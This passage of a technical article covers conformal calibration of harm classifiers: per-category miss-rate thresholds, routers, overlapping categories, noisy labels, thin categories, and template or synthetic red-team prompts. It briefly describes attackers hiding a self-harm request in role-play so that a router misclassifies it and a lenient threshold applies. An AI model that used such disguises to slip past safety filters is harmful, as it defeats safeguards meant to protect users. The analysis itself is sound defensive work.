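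The operator never checked the high-scoring prompts for odd wording, so the change removed prompts because of their scores. If similar new prompts still count as self-harm, the average miss rate for self-harm is 7/200, or 3.5%, instead of 2%.

Operators can still use data other than the calibration data to design the categories. Vovk allows the categories to depend on the training set. For example, an operator could group the training prompts by the scores they receive, write down a rule for each group, and apply those rules unchanged to the calibration set.

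Choosing the limit after seeing the calibration scores causes a similar problem. Suppose an operator wants a threshold of at least 0.3 to keep false alarms down, and reports the lowest miss-rate limit that allows it. If a threshold of 0.3 truly misses 3% of the category, about 15% of calibration sets of 199 prompts will have three or fewer prompts scoring below 0.3. In those cases, the operator reports a limit of 2% or less, which is below the true miss rate.

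An operator who wants to choose a limit after seeing the thresholds can list a few candidate limits in advance and apply the union bound to them as well. With five candidates, each gets a 1% chance of failure. *SAFEVPR* describes this kind of correction for five candidate thresholds, but its own method scans every threshold within a bin without correcting for the number tried. It also fits the bins on the same data, so the paper calls the result a heuristic.

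Using the calibration set to choose between finished classifiers also breaks the guarantee, just as training on it does. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example in a textbook exercise, where someone compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one. That model may have done better partly because of the particular prompts in the set, and it won't have the same advantage on new prompts. An operator who has already chosen a classifier this way can freeze the classifier, categories and limits, then set the thresholds again on new calibration prompts.

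## Prompts that fit several categories or whose category is unknown

Mondrian calibration produces a threshold for each category, but a system can apply those thresholds only if it knows a new prompt's category. Red teams and annotators label the calibration prompts, but live prompts arrive without labels, and the harmless ones have no harm type. The operator can flag a prompt if any category's score is high enough, apply the lowest threshold to every prompt, or predict the category and use its threshold.

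### Flagging on any category's score

Some classifiers give each prompt a separate score for each category, such as one for self-harm and one for fraud. The operator calibrates a threshold for each score on prompts from that category. The system flags a new prompt if any score reaches its threshold.

Each category keeps its guarantee under this any-score rule. The system misses a self-harm prompt only if every score, including the self-harm score, falls below its threshold. With a 2% limit, the self-harm score does so for at most 2% of self-harm prompts on average, so the system also misses at most 2% of them on average.

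The any-score rule causes extra false alarms because each additional score is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If twelve scores each flag 1% of harmless prompts, the rule flags 1% of them when all twelve flag the same prompts, 11.4% when the scores are independent, and 12% when no two flag the same prompt.

Some of this caution is unnecessary. If the violence score catches half of the self-harm prompts that the self-harm score misses, the system misses only 1% of self-harm prompts, and the self-harm threshold could be higher. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) studies this effect in methods that calibrate groups separately and then combine the results. One of its examples has three possible labels and a limit of 0.10 on the average loss. At least one group's average loss was 0.06 or less under every adjustment they made to each label's scores.

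The operator can avoid this waste by calibrating the combined rule. The operator uses separate data to fix an adjustment for each score, then takes a prompt's highest adjusted score as its overall score. A self-harm calibration prompt now counts as caught if its adjusted violence score is high enough. Calibrating the overall score within each category gives one threshold per category, and the system applies the lowest. Aldirawi and Guo prove that every category keeps its guarantee, whatever the adjustments. However, the single threshold must be low enough for the hardest category, and they found that neither approach was always more efficient.

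### Applying the lowest threshold

Many classifiers give only one score, for harm in general. Suppose calibration on three categories gives these thresholds:

| Category | Threshold | Harmless prompts at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| Self-harm | 0.31 | 3% |
| Bioweapons | 0.12 | 14% |

A system that can't tell the categories apart can apply the lowest category threshold, 0.12, to every prompt, which keeps every category within its limit. But it then flags 14% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% at the fraud threshold. Whether the extra false positives are acceptable depends on how much the operator values a guarantee for the worst category over one for the whole mix.

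Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, arrive at the same rule by way of p-values. For each category, the new prompt's p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts in the category that score at or below the new prompt) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means the prompt scores lower than nearly all known harmful prompts in the category. The max-p rule flags the prompt if its highest p-value across the categories is above α.

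When the categories share a score, the max-p rule is equivalent to using the lowest threshold. A category's threshold is its k-th lowest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If a prompt scores below the threshold, at most k − 1 calibration scores are at or below its score, so p is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. If it scores at or above the threshold, at least k calibration scores are at or below its score, so p is at least (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is more than α. The highest p-value therefore exceeds α exactly when the prompt reaches at least one category's threshold. When each category has a separate score, this is the any-score rule.

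Yang and Jin prove that the max-p guarantee holds for a new case from any one of the calibration sources, or from any mixture of them with unknown weights. For a harm classifier, the sources are the categories. A prompt is missed only if its highest p-value is at most α, which requires the p-value for its own category to be at most α. That happens with probability at most α. The miss rate for a mixture is a weighted average of the categories' miss rates, so it can't exceed α either, whatever the weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to categories missing from the calibration set.

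A single category with too few calibration prompts can make the lowest-threshold rule useless. If bioweapons has only 40 prompts and a 2% miss-rate limit, k is 0 and its threshold must be low enough to flag every prompt. The system then flags all traffic, however many examples the other categories have, unless the operator pools bioweapons with related categories.

Adding categories also makes the rule stricter than necessary, because the lowest of many thresholds is low partly by chance. Suppose twelve categories have identical score distributions, 99 calibration prompts each and a 1% limit. Each category's threshold is its lowest calibration score, so the shared threshold is the lowest of all 1,188 scores. The average miss rate is then 1/1,189, or 0.08%, about a twelfth of the limit. With 999 prompts per category, the average miss rate is about 0.55%.

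Because max-p is valid for any score, the operator can train a score to make max-p less conservative. Yang and Jin do this for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that should include the right one and be as short as possible. Their score for an answer is a weighted sum of its estimated probabilities under the different sources, with more weight on the sources that are hardest to cover for that case.

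The simulations used three sources, with 2,000 examples from each and a 10% limit on errors. In a task with six possible answers, the trained score produced prediction sets 34.39% smaller than those from max-p with a separately trained score for each source. In a task that required predicting a number, the intervals were about 22% narrower.

They also tested the method on satellite images from six regions, wealth estimates for urban and rural areas, and the use of medical services by two racial groups. Calibrating on a single source often failed on the others. In the wealth task, as few as about 60% of intervals contained the true value, against a target of 90%. The trained score came close to 90% even for the worst source, with smaller sets than ordinary max-p. A harm classifier would similarly produce fewer false alarms, although the percentages might differ.

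### Predicting the category first

A third option is to have a model (a "router") predict each prompt's category, then use the threshold for that category. This avoids applying the bioweapons threshold to every prompt. But if the router makes mistakes, the guarantee for the true category no longer holds.

Suppose the router sends 10% of self-harm prompts to fraud, where the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.31. If 2% of self-harm prompts score below 0.31 and 40% score below 0.70, and the misrouted prompts score like the rest, the miss rate for self-harm is

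0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%

This miss rate is almost three times the 2% limit. If every misrouted prompt scored below 0.70, the rate would be 11.8%. In general, the miss rate can exceed the limit by up to the share of prompts that the router sends to the wrong category.

Attackers can also cause routing errors deliberately. In the earlier example from BELLS-O, a role-play about an engineer at a power company contained a self-harm question about cold medicine. A router that judged the prompt by its setting might classify it as infrastructure, which would help the attacker if that category had a higher threshold.

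The operator can run the finished router on the calibration prompts, group them by predicted category while ignoring the human category labels, and calibrate within each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Mondrian guarantee holds for any fixed rule that assigns examples to groups, so it holds for the router's predicted categories even when they are wrong. The system is then guaranteed to miss at most 2% of the harmful prompts that the router classifies as self-harm.

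Limiting the miss rate in each predicted group can still leave a much higher miss rate among true self-harm prompts. Suppose there are 900 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts, and the router's only mistake is to send ten of the self-harm prompts to fraud. The predicted fraud group then has 910 prompts, so a 2% limit allows about 18 misses, which could include all ten misrouted prompts. If 2% of the 90 correctly routed self-harm prompts are also missed, the self-harm miss rate is about 11.8%, even though both predicted groups meet the limit.

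Calibrating by predicted category also makes the guarantee depend on the mix of harms again, which calibrating by true category avoids. For example, the predicted fraud group contains both fraud prompts and misrouted self-harm prompts, and their proportions in the calibration set have to match those in real traffic.

The operator can use a router and still protect the true categories by correcting the thresholds. The operator first subtracts the predicted category's threshold from each prompt's score. If fraud's threshold is 0.70, a prompt that scores 0.60 and is routed to fraud has an adjusted score of −0.10. The operator then calibrates the adjusted score within each true category, using fresh calibration prompts, and applies the lowest resulting threshold. If self-harm needs a threshold of −0.25 and no category needs a lower one, every original threshold drops by 0.25, so fraud's falls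 to 0.45. The result by Aldirawi and Guo on adjustments learned from separate data covers this procedure. A more accurate router needs a smaller correction, which causes fewer false alarms.

### Overlapping categories

A request for a message that blackmails someone and urges them to hurt themselves belongs to both the fraud and self-harm categories. Mondrian calibration requires categories that don't overlap, but the any-score and lowest-threshold rules allow overlap. The operator puts the prompt in both calibration sets, and each category's guarantee still holds.

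When categories overlap, the overall miss rate can exceed the limit even if every category meets it. Suppose 100 harmful prompts fall into two categories of 60, with 20 prompts in both. If the system misses three prompts that belong only to the first category and three that belong only to the second, each category has a miss rate of 5%, but the overall rate is 6%. Aldirawi and Guo suggest treating the whole population as one more group, which adds a guarantee for the overall rate.

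Overlap also arises when the operator classifies prompts by both harm type and attack family. Twelve harm types and twelve attack families form a grid of 144 cells, such as bioweapons requests in role-play. If 2,400 calibration prompts are spread evenly, each row and column has 200, which is enough for a 1% limit, but each cell has only about 17, which is too few. Real collections are less even, so many cells would have far fewer.

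The number of cells grows even faster if a prompt can have several harm types or combine several attacks. Aldirawi and Guo note that m overlapping groups can form as many as 2ᵐ cells. For 24 groups, that is almost 17 million.

Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, explain why splitting groups into cells weakens the guarantee for the original groups. They use Vovk's rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, under which the miss rate can exceed α by up to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration examples in the group. At 95% confidence, this margin is 8.7 percentage points for a row of 200 prompts and about 30 points for a cell of 17. The tighter binomial rule also depends on n.

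If every cell meets a limit, so does every row and column, because the miss rate of a row or column is a weighted average of its cells' rates. But every row and column can meet the limit even when a cell doesn't. Suppose each row and column has a miss rate of at most 2%, 5% of bioweapons prompts use role-play, and 10% of role-play prompts concern bioweapons. By the α/w bound, the limit on the bioweapons row allows a miss rate of up to 40% in the shared cell, and the limit on the role-play column allows up to 20%. The system could therefore miss one in five bioweapons requests made through role-play without breaking either limit.

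### Thresholds for rows and columns

If a prompt's harm type and attack family are both known, the system can apply the lower of the two corresponding thresholds. This keeps the miss rate within its limit for every harm type and every attack family, but Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that the rule is systematically too cautious. A harm classifier that uses it will raise more false alarms than the limits require.

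Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid much of this excess by fitting all the thresholds together. Applied to the grid, their method assigns one number to each harm type and one to each attack family, and a prompt's threshold is the sum of its two numbers, so the method fits 24 numbers instead of 144 thresholds.

The fit minimizes a quantity called the pinball loss. For a harmful prompt with score s and threshold T, the loss is

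- α(s − T) if the system catches the prompt
- (1 − α)(T − s) if it misses the prompt

A slight increase in the number for self-harm changes the loss only on self-harm prompts. The loss falls at a rate of α for each prompt caught and rises at a rate of 1 − α for each prompt missed. These effects cancel at the minimum, so the system misses a share α of self-harm prompts there. The same holds for every other harm type and attack family, apart from small deviations caused by prompts that score exactly at their thresholds.

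This fit balances only the calibration prompts. To get a guarantee for a new prompt, Gibbs and colleagues include it in the fit as though it were another harmful example, then check whether its score reaches its fitted threshold. The fit treats all n + 1 prompts alike, so if the new prompt is harmful, the system misses it with probability at most α in each of its groups. The guarantee holds on average, and the system has to update the fit for every new prompt.

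The method can still be stricter than necessary. For continuous scores, a group's miss rate is at most |G|/((n + 1)P) below the limit α, where |G| is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration prompts and P is the group's share of harmful prompts. With 24 groups, 2,400 calibration prompts and P = 1/12, that gap is 12 percentage points, so under a 2% limit the true miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2%. A randomized version brings the rate to exactly 2% in every group.

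Jung and colleagues fit the thresholds only once, which makes it faster to process new prompts. One of their algorithms, BatchGCP, minimizes the pinball loss as above. The other, BatchMVP, checks the error rate among prompts in the same group that receive the same threshold. Where that rate is off target, it shifts the threshold for those prompts, then repeats the process. This prevents excessive caution at one threshold from offsetting errors at another.

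Both algorithms have high-confidence guarantees, but a group's error rate can miss the target by a margin that shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, fitting only once produced noticeably more errors than the target, even with 20 calibration examples per fitted parameter. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives another high-confidence bound that holds for all groups at once, but notes that Gibbs and colleagues' on-average guarantee can be substantially sharper.

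Deng and colleagues calibrate a separate predictor for each group, then use more data to learn how to combine them into one that does nearly as well for each group as that group's own predictor. This avoids the smoothness assumptions that Jung and colleagues make about the scores, and the extra error shrinks faster.

All of these methods require groups that the system can identify from the input. The operator could use predicted harm types and attack families, but the guarantees would then apply to the predicted groups, as with a router. The methods also give guarantees only for rows and columns, so they don't limit the miss rate in a cell that is unusually hard for the classifier.

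### Partial membership

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends these methods to groups that the system can't observe. It uses the probability that a prompt belongs to each group instead of assigning the prompt to one. For a harm classifier, this is the probability that the prompt would belong to a category if it were harmful, so it is defined even for harmless prompts.

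Suppose a prompt has a 70% chance of being about self-harm and a 30% chance of being about fraud, and the fitted numbers for the two categories are 0.31 and 0.70. The prompt's threshold is then 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.70, or about 0.43.

The fit balances misses within each category, weighting each prompt by its membership in that category. When membership is a probability and the probabilities are correct, this gives the same result on average as counting the true members. Among many prompts that each have a 70% chance of being self-harm, for example, about 70% are. The method can therefore target the true categories without having their labels. This requires that the true category add no information about the score beyond what the inputs used to compute the probability already provide, which holds, for example, if the probability is based on the full text.

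The theorem assumes these probabilities are known, but in practice the operator has to estimate them. The guarantee also allows an error that grows as a category becomes rarer. For the grid with 2,400 prompts and a 2% limit, the known terms of the bound alone add up to about 83 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Reducing those terms to one percentage point would take about 12 million prompts.

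The method did better in experiments than this bound suggests. Bairaktari and colleagues predicted people's incomes in 31 US states without giving the system each person's state. They used 4,000 calibration examples per state. Their method had the smallest average deviation from the target error rate and the smallest gap between states.

They also tested it on toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by whether a comment was toxic and which of eight demographic attributes it mentioned. The method came closest to the target with more than 500 calibration examples per group on average. With an average of 250, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. This suggests that partial membership could reduce false alarms where data are plentiful. For small limits on misses, however, the max-p rule has a much stronger guarantee.

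| Method | Groups covered by the guarantee | What the system needs to know about a live prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Max-p (any score or lowest threshold) | True categories, on average | Only its score or scores |
| Router, calibrated by predicted category | Predicted categories, on average | Predicted category |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Visible overlapping groups, on average | Its groups |
| Jung and colleagues, Deng and colleagues | Visible overlapping groups, with high confidence and an error margin | Its groups |
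| Bairaktari and colleagues, partial membership | True categories, with high confidence and an error margin | Accurate membership probabilities |

### Wrong category labels in the calibration set

The guarantees for true categories assume that the calibration labels are correct. If some are wrong, calibration limits the miss rate among prompts labeled with a category, which may differ from the miss rate among prompts that truly belong to it. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) shows that the guarantee shifts by exactly the average difference between these two rates at the chosen threshold.

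Suppose 10% of the prompts labelled self-harm are really fraud, and they are typical fraud prompts. At a threshold that misses 2% of the labelled group,

2% = 0.9 × (self-harm miss rate) + 0.1 × (fraud miss rate)

The true miss rate for self-harm is 2.2% if no fraud prompts score below the threshold, but 1.3% if 8% of them do. Label errors can therefore make the threshold too lenient or too strict.

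Sesia and colleagues also give a condition under which such errors only make the method more cautious. Each category must have its own score, and its true members must tend to score higher on it than other prompts do. This is plausible for the any-score rule, since fraud prompts should usually get lower self-harm scores than self-harm prompts do. On a set of images with imperfect human labels, standard conformal prediction was more cautious than necessary. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) also finds that noisy labels usually lead to excess caution, with exceptions when the errors are adversarial.

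With one shared score, the condition can hold for every category only if they all have the same score distribution. Mislabelling puts the category with the lowest scores most at risk, because prompts wrongly assigned to it tend to score higher and so raise its threshold. Under the lowest-threshold rule, the system may apply that threshold to all traffic.

Labeling errors can matter more when they depend on a prompt's wording. Annotators may be most likely to mislabel disguised prompts, which the classifier may also be most likely to miss. Suppose 5% of self-harm prompts are disguised as role-play about a power company, and annotators label all of them as cyberattacks. If the system misses every disguised prompt and 2% of the other self-harm prompts, which is the limit, the true miss rate for self-harm is 0.95 × 2% + 5%, or 6.9%.

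If the operator knows how often each label is wrong, and the errors depend only on the true category, the operator can correct for them. Suppose that 10% of self-harm labels should be fraud, as before, and 5% of fraud labels should be self-harm. If a threshold misses 2% of prompts labelled self-harm and 0.2% of those labelled fraud, solving two equations for the true miss rates gives about 2.2% for self-harm. Sesia and colleagues build this calculation into the choice of threshold and add a safety margin for sampling error. With 1,000 prompts under each label, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. That exceeds the 2% limit, so the corrected method would flag everything.

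Guarantees for less well understood label errors remain an open problem. Yang and Jin leave open the case where sources must be inferred, and *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists noisy group labels as future work. For small limits, having a second annotator check the labels is usually more practical. The annotator should not see the scores, since rechecking only the lowest-scoring prompts would invalidate the guarantee.

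## Categories with few examples

Suppose an operator wants to miss at most 1% of bioweapons prompts but has only 30 examples for calibration. Then α(n + 1) = 0.01 × 31 = 0.31, which rounds down to k = 0, and the conformal rule flags everything. The operator can get a usable threshold by accepting a higher limit, sharing data with other categories or adding prompts derived from existing ones, but each of these changes what the guarantee covers.

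### Why a better rule doesn't help

Luo and colleagues prove that a small sample forces false alarms. If a system has T dangerous examples and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, its false-alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + T)ε

With a 1% limit, this is 69% for 30 examples and 39% for 60, and it reaches zero at 99. The conformal rule also stops flagging everything at 99 examples.

The proof covers systems, including randomized ones, whose guarantee holds for any distribution of scores and that use only the new score's rank among the examples. For instance, a randomized system could use the lowest bioweapons score as its threshold 31% of the time and flag everything the other 69%. The lowest-score threshold misses 1/31 of bioweapons prompts on average, so this system misses 0.31 × 1/31, or 1%. Its false-alarm rate is 69% even if every harmless prompt scores below every bioweapons prompt.

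Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for all rules, including those that use the exact scores or the text. In *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) show that a method valid for every exchangeable distribution must also be valid for any fixed collection of data in random order. This result is enough to prove the conjecture.

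We can see why this gives the bound by adding a harmless prompt, such as a request for a bread recipe, to the 30 bioweapons prompts. The guarantee assumes nothing about what harmful prompts look like, so it must hold even if these 31 were the only harmful prompts. Each would then be equally likely to be the new prompt, with the other 30 as the calibration set. Their 31 probabilities of being let through must average at most 1%, so they add up to at most 31%. The recipe's probability can't exceed that total, so the rule flags the recipe at least 69% of the time.

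The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes a related theorem that any method that ignores the order of the data and is valid for all distributions is equivalent to conformal prediction with some choice of score. With 30 examples and a 1% limit, the operator can therefore avoid the false alarms only by making a further assumption, such as that bioweapons prompts score like chemical weapons prompts.

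### Accepting a looser limit

With 30 examples, the tightest possible limit on the miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%, using the lowest score as the threshold. For 95% confidence, the tightest limit is 9.5%. Both guarantees still hold for bioweapons prompts specifically, without any assumption about other categories.

A category with only the minimum number of examples may still have many false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5/ε − 1 examples were enough for good results in their driving and robotics tests. That is 29 examples for a 5% limit and 149 for a 1% limit.

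### Merging categories

The operator could instead merge the 30 bioweapons prompts with 40 about chemical weapons and 30 about nuclear weapons. The merged category has 100 prompts, so k = 1 and a 1% limit is possible. But the limit applies to the merged category as a whole, and it holds only if the three types appear in the same proportions in the calibration set as in real traffic.

After merging, a weaker guarantee still holds for bioweapons prompts alone. The threshold is the lowest of all 100 scores, so it can't be higher than the lowest bioweapons score, and the system misses at most 3.2% of bioweapons prompts on average. In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest score in a merged category, it can't be higher than the k-th lowest bioweapons score, so the average bioweapons miss rate is at most k/31.

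This limit becomes much weaker if the other category is large. Merging the 30 bioweapons prompts with 970 fraud prompts gives k = 10. If the ten lowest scores all belong to bioweapons prompts, the system misses 10/31 (32%) of bioweapons prompts while meeting the 1% limit for the merged category.

### Moving up a hierarchy of harms

*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) describes an algorithm that chooses which categories to merge. The operator arranges the categories in a tree and sets a minimum number of calibration examples per group. The algorithm starts at each category and moves up the tree until it reaches a group that meets the minimum.

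For example, bioweapons might belong to a group for biological and chemical weapons, which belongs to a larger group for all weapons of mass destruction:

| Level | Calibration prompts | Enough for a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | 30 | No |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 70 | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 100 | Yes |

Bioweapons prompts therefore get the threshold for weapons of mass destruction, while a fraud category with 400 prompts keeps its own. If no smaller group is large enough, the algorithm reaches the top of the tree, where the threshold is the same as in pooled calibration.

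The guarantee applies to the group where the algorithm stops, provided that every category in the group uses the group's threshold. If the operator later collects 150 chemical weapons prompts and gives that category its own threshold, the operator has to recalibrate the other weapons categories without the chemical weapons prompts. Otherwise, the group's guarantee no longer holds for the system in use.

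### Clustering by score distribution

Categories with related meanings can still have very different scores. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, instead group categories whose scores are distributed similarly. Adapted to a harm classifier, their method has five steps:

1. Randomly split the calibration prompts into a clustering set and a threshold set.
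2. For each category, calculate several percentiles of its scores in the clustering set. These are the 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th and 50th, plus the one that corresponds to the limit α.
3. Put categories with too few clustering prompts into a leftover group. The minimum is 9 prompts for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.
4. Group the other categories by their percentiles using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, giving more weight to categories with more prompts.
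5. Apply the conformal rule to each cluster's prompts in the threshold set. Categories in the leftover group get the pooled threshold, calculated from the whole threshold set.

The split prevents the operator from choosing categories after seeing the calibration scores.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four image collections, each with 100 to 1,000 classes. For each image, the system listed possible labels, and it missed if the list left out the correct one. The limit on misses was 10%. When they applied pooled calibration to 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the overall miss rate was 10.2%, but the system missed 49.2% of water jugs and only 0.8% of flamingos.

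They then varied the average number of calibration images per class from 10 to 150 and repeated each test on ten random splits. The next table gives results for ImageNet with a standard score. Each cell shows the average gap between a class's miss rate and 10%, in percentage points, with the average number of labels per list in brackets.

| Method | 10 images per class | 20 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
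| Pooled threshold | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.3 (1.9) | 5.2 (1.9) |
| Separate thresholds | 7.7 (354.4) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.4 (5.1) | 2.8 (4.2) |
| Clustered thresholds | 4.9 (2.5) | 3.9 (2.7) | 3.1 (2.6) | 2.8 (2.7) |

With ten images per class, separate thresholds produced lists of 354 labels on average, which is equivalent to a very high false-alarm rate in a harm classifier. At 20 and 50 images per class, clustering gave a smaller gap than either separate thresholds or pooled calibration, and its lists were almost as short as the pooled ones.

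The benefit of clustering depended on the data and the score. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal images with very uneven class sizes, clustering reduced the gap only from 7.0 to 6.4 points at an average of 20 images per class. At an average of 75, separate thresholds had a smaller gap than clustered ones, 4.8 points against 5.3. On ImageNet with a different score, APS, pooled and clustered thresholds both had a gap of 2.6 points at 20 images per class.

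Ding and colleagues recommend pooled calibration when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, clustering when classes average about 20 to 75, and separate thresholds when every class has at least 100. These figures come from tests with a 10% limit. The smallest usable calibration set is 11 times as large for a 1% limit, so the ranges would probably be much higher.

Their default settings would also suit a typical harm classifier poorly. With 12 categories of 200 prompts each, the defaults put about 14% of the prompts in the clustering set, or 28 per category. A 1% limit requires 99 per category, so every category would get the pooled threshold. An even split would solve this for the larger categories, but the 30 bioweapons prompts would still go to the leftover group.

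### From a cluster's guarantee to one category

Clustering guarantees a miss rate of at most α for each cluster as a whole. If all the categories in a cluster have the same score distribution, the limit also holds for each of them. Otherwise, a category's miss rate can exceed α by an amount that depends on how different the distributions are.

Ding and colleagues measure this difference by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To compute it for two categories, take the share of each category's examples that score below a threshold, and find the largest difference between the two shares at any threshold. If no two categories in a cluster are more than d apart, each has a miss rate of at most α + d, because the cluster's miss rate is a weighted average of its categories' miss rates and so no category's rate can be more than d above it.

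Even a small distance matters when the limit is low. If d is three percentage points, a 1% limit for the cluster guarantees only a 4% limit for each category. The operator also has to estimate d, and an estimate from 30 prompts is very rough. At 95% confidence, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of about 25 percentage points. The resulting limit would be much higher than the 9.5% limit the operator can guarantee from the same prompts without clustering.

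The actual miss rate is often lower than the distance bound implies. Dewolf simulated clusters of three normal distributions and found that a similar bound was generally too pessimistic. Dewolf also points out that very different phenomena can have similar score distributions. A cluster might therefore combine bioweapons with fraud, and retraining the classifier could change one category's scores without changing the other's.

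### Later methods for very thin categories

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, note that clustering effectively gives rare classes the pooled threshold. They propose a weighted average of the class's own threshold and the pooled one. If the bioweapons threshold is 0, which flags everything, and the pooled threshold is 0.31, equal weights give 0.155.

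Averaging the two thresholds guarantees an overall miss rate of at most 2α. The averaged threshold is never above the higher of the two, so any prompt it misses is also missed by at least one of them. Each original threshold misses at most α of all harmful prompts, so together they miss at most 2α. In the experiments, the overall miss rate was close to α. The method doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the miss rate for bioweapons.

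*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) goes further by estimating thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. The method uses features of the classifier's weights that show how close each class is to its competitors. It fits a relationship between these features and the thresholds of classes that have calibration data, then uses it to predict an adjustment for classes without any.

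An experiment on ImageNet removed all calibration images for 300 classes. Compared with the pooled threshold, the method lowered the highest miss rate among those classes by 5.8 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 11.0), with lists of the same average length. This was 42% of the improvement possible with access to the test labels. The predictions helped only when the method scaled them down to about a tenth of their original size. Without scaling, they made the highest miss rate much higher.

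The guarantee covers only the overall miss rate for the classes used in calibration. The method also requires a classifier with a separate output for each category. With the nine features used, it requires calibration data for at least 11 categories. Many harm classifiers don't meet these conditions.

Other recent methods change how the system groups inputs or how developers train the classifier. In *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, Lavi (2026) clusters individual inputs by their internal representations and uses the mix of labels in nearby clusters. This method gave the best class coverage in 15 of 16 comparisons on images and text. In *Class Adaptive Conformal Training*, Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) train the classifier to produce shorter lists for each class, including rare ones. Better training can reduce false alarms once there are enough examples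 to set a threshold, but it can't reduce the number of examples needed for a given guarantee.

### Variants of one template

Red teams often expand a small collection by rewriting each prompt in several ways, as in BELLS-O. If a classifier misses one variant of a prompt, it's more likely to miss the others, so each variant adds less information than an independent prompt would.

Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent examples with the formula

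n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between misses on two variants of the same template. For 300 prompts from 30 templates of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/5.5, or about 55. Each template is worth about 1.8 independent prompts. Adding more variants can never bring this above 2, because the limit is 1/ρ.

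The 300 prompts estimate an average miss rate about as precisely as 55 independent prompts would, but that doesn't mean the conformal rule can treat them as 55 exchangeable prompts. If an attacker uses a new template, the calibration variants resemble one another more than they resemble the new prompt, so they aren't exchangeable with it.

Drawing one prompt at random from each template solves this problem, as long as the templates are exchangeable with those that attackers use. The 300 prompts then provide only 30 calibration examples, and the tightest limit is again 3.2%. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) warns that the results can vary widely from one draw to another because the method discards so much data.

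*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) reduces this variation by repeating the draw many times and averaging the p-values. This weakens the guarantee from α to 2α, so the operator has to set α to 0.5% to guarantee a 1% limit. That requires at least 200 templates, however many variants each template has.

When dividing prompts between training and calibration, the operator should also keep all variants of a template in the same set. Suppose instead that each template has ten variants and each variant is equally likely to go to either set. The chance that all ten end up in the same set is only about 0.2%, so almost every template will appear in both. The classifier will then do better on the calibration prompts than on prompts from new templates, and the threshold will be too high. The operator should also keep templates whole when setting aside prompts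 for clustering or testing.

### Synthetic prompts

A language model can write thousands of bioweapons prompts, but they may not be exchangeable with real ones. The model may repeat the same phrasing, leave out technical details or avoid the most dangerous requests because of its safety training. If the operator gives it the 30 real prompts as examples, many of its outputs may be variants of those prompts.

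Simply adding synthetic prompts to the calibration set can therefore cause a high miss rate. With 30 real prompts and 970 synthetic ones, k is 10, as in the merger with fraud. If the classifier gives all the synthetic prompts high scores, the ten lowest scores may all belong to real prompts, and the system could miss 32% of new real prompts.

*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic data but limits the damage it can do. The method calculates where each real score would probably rank among the synthetic scores if both came from the same distribution. It then uses the synthetic threshold, but keeps it within a range set by the real scores.

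For 30 real prompts and a 1% limit, suitable settings reduce this to a simple rule. The operator calculates a threshold from the synthetic prompts and uses either that or the lowest real score, whichever is lower. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the synthetic prompts score like real ones, the miss rate is about 1% or less.
- If they are too easy, the lowest real score limits the miss rate to 3.2% on average.
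- If they are too hard, the threshold is lower than necessary and causes more false alarms.

The 3.2% limit holds whatever the synthetic prompts are like, even if the operator chose them for their similarity to the real ones. No lower limit is possible without assumptions about the synthetic data, because it would conflict with the bound on false alarms.

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with generated images, and on tabular data with older records in place of synthetic ones. The method made predictions more precise with as few as 15 real examples. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other losses by combining calibration on real data alone with calibration on real and synthetic data together. Neither set of results shows how closely generated prompts match those of real attackers.

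### Dividing a labelling budget

The best way to divide a fixed number of labels among categories depends on the guarantee. Suppose an operator can label 1,000 harmful prompts in ten categories and wants a 1% limit on the miss rate in each. An equal split gives each category 100 labels, just above the minimum of 99 for an on-average guarantee. Suppose instead that the operator divides the labels in proportion to traffic. If bioweapons prompts make up 2% of traffic, that category gets only 20 labels, too few for a usable threshold.

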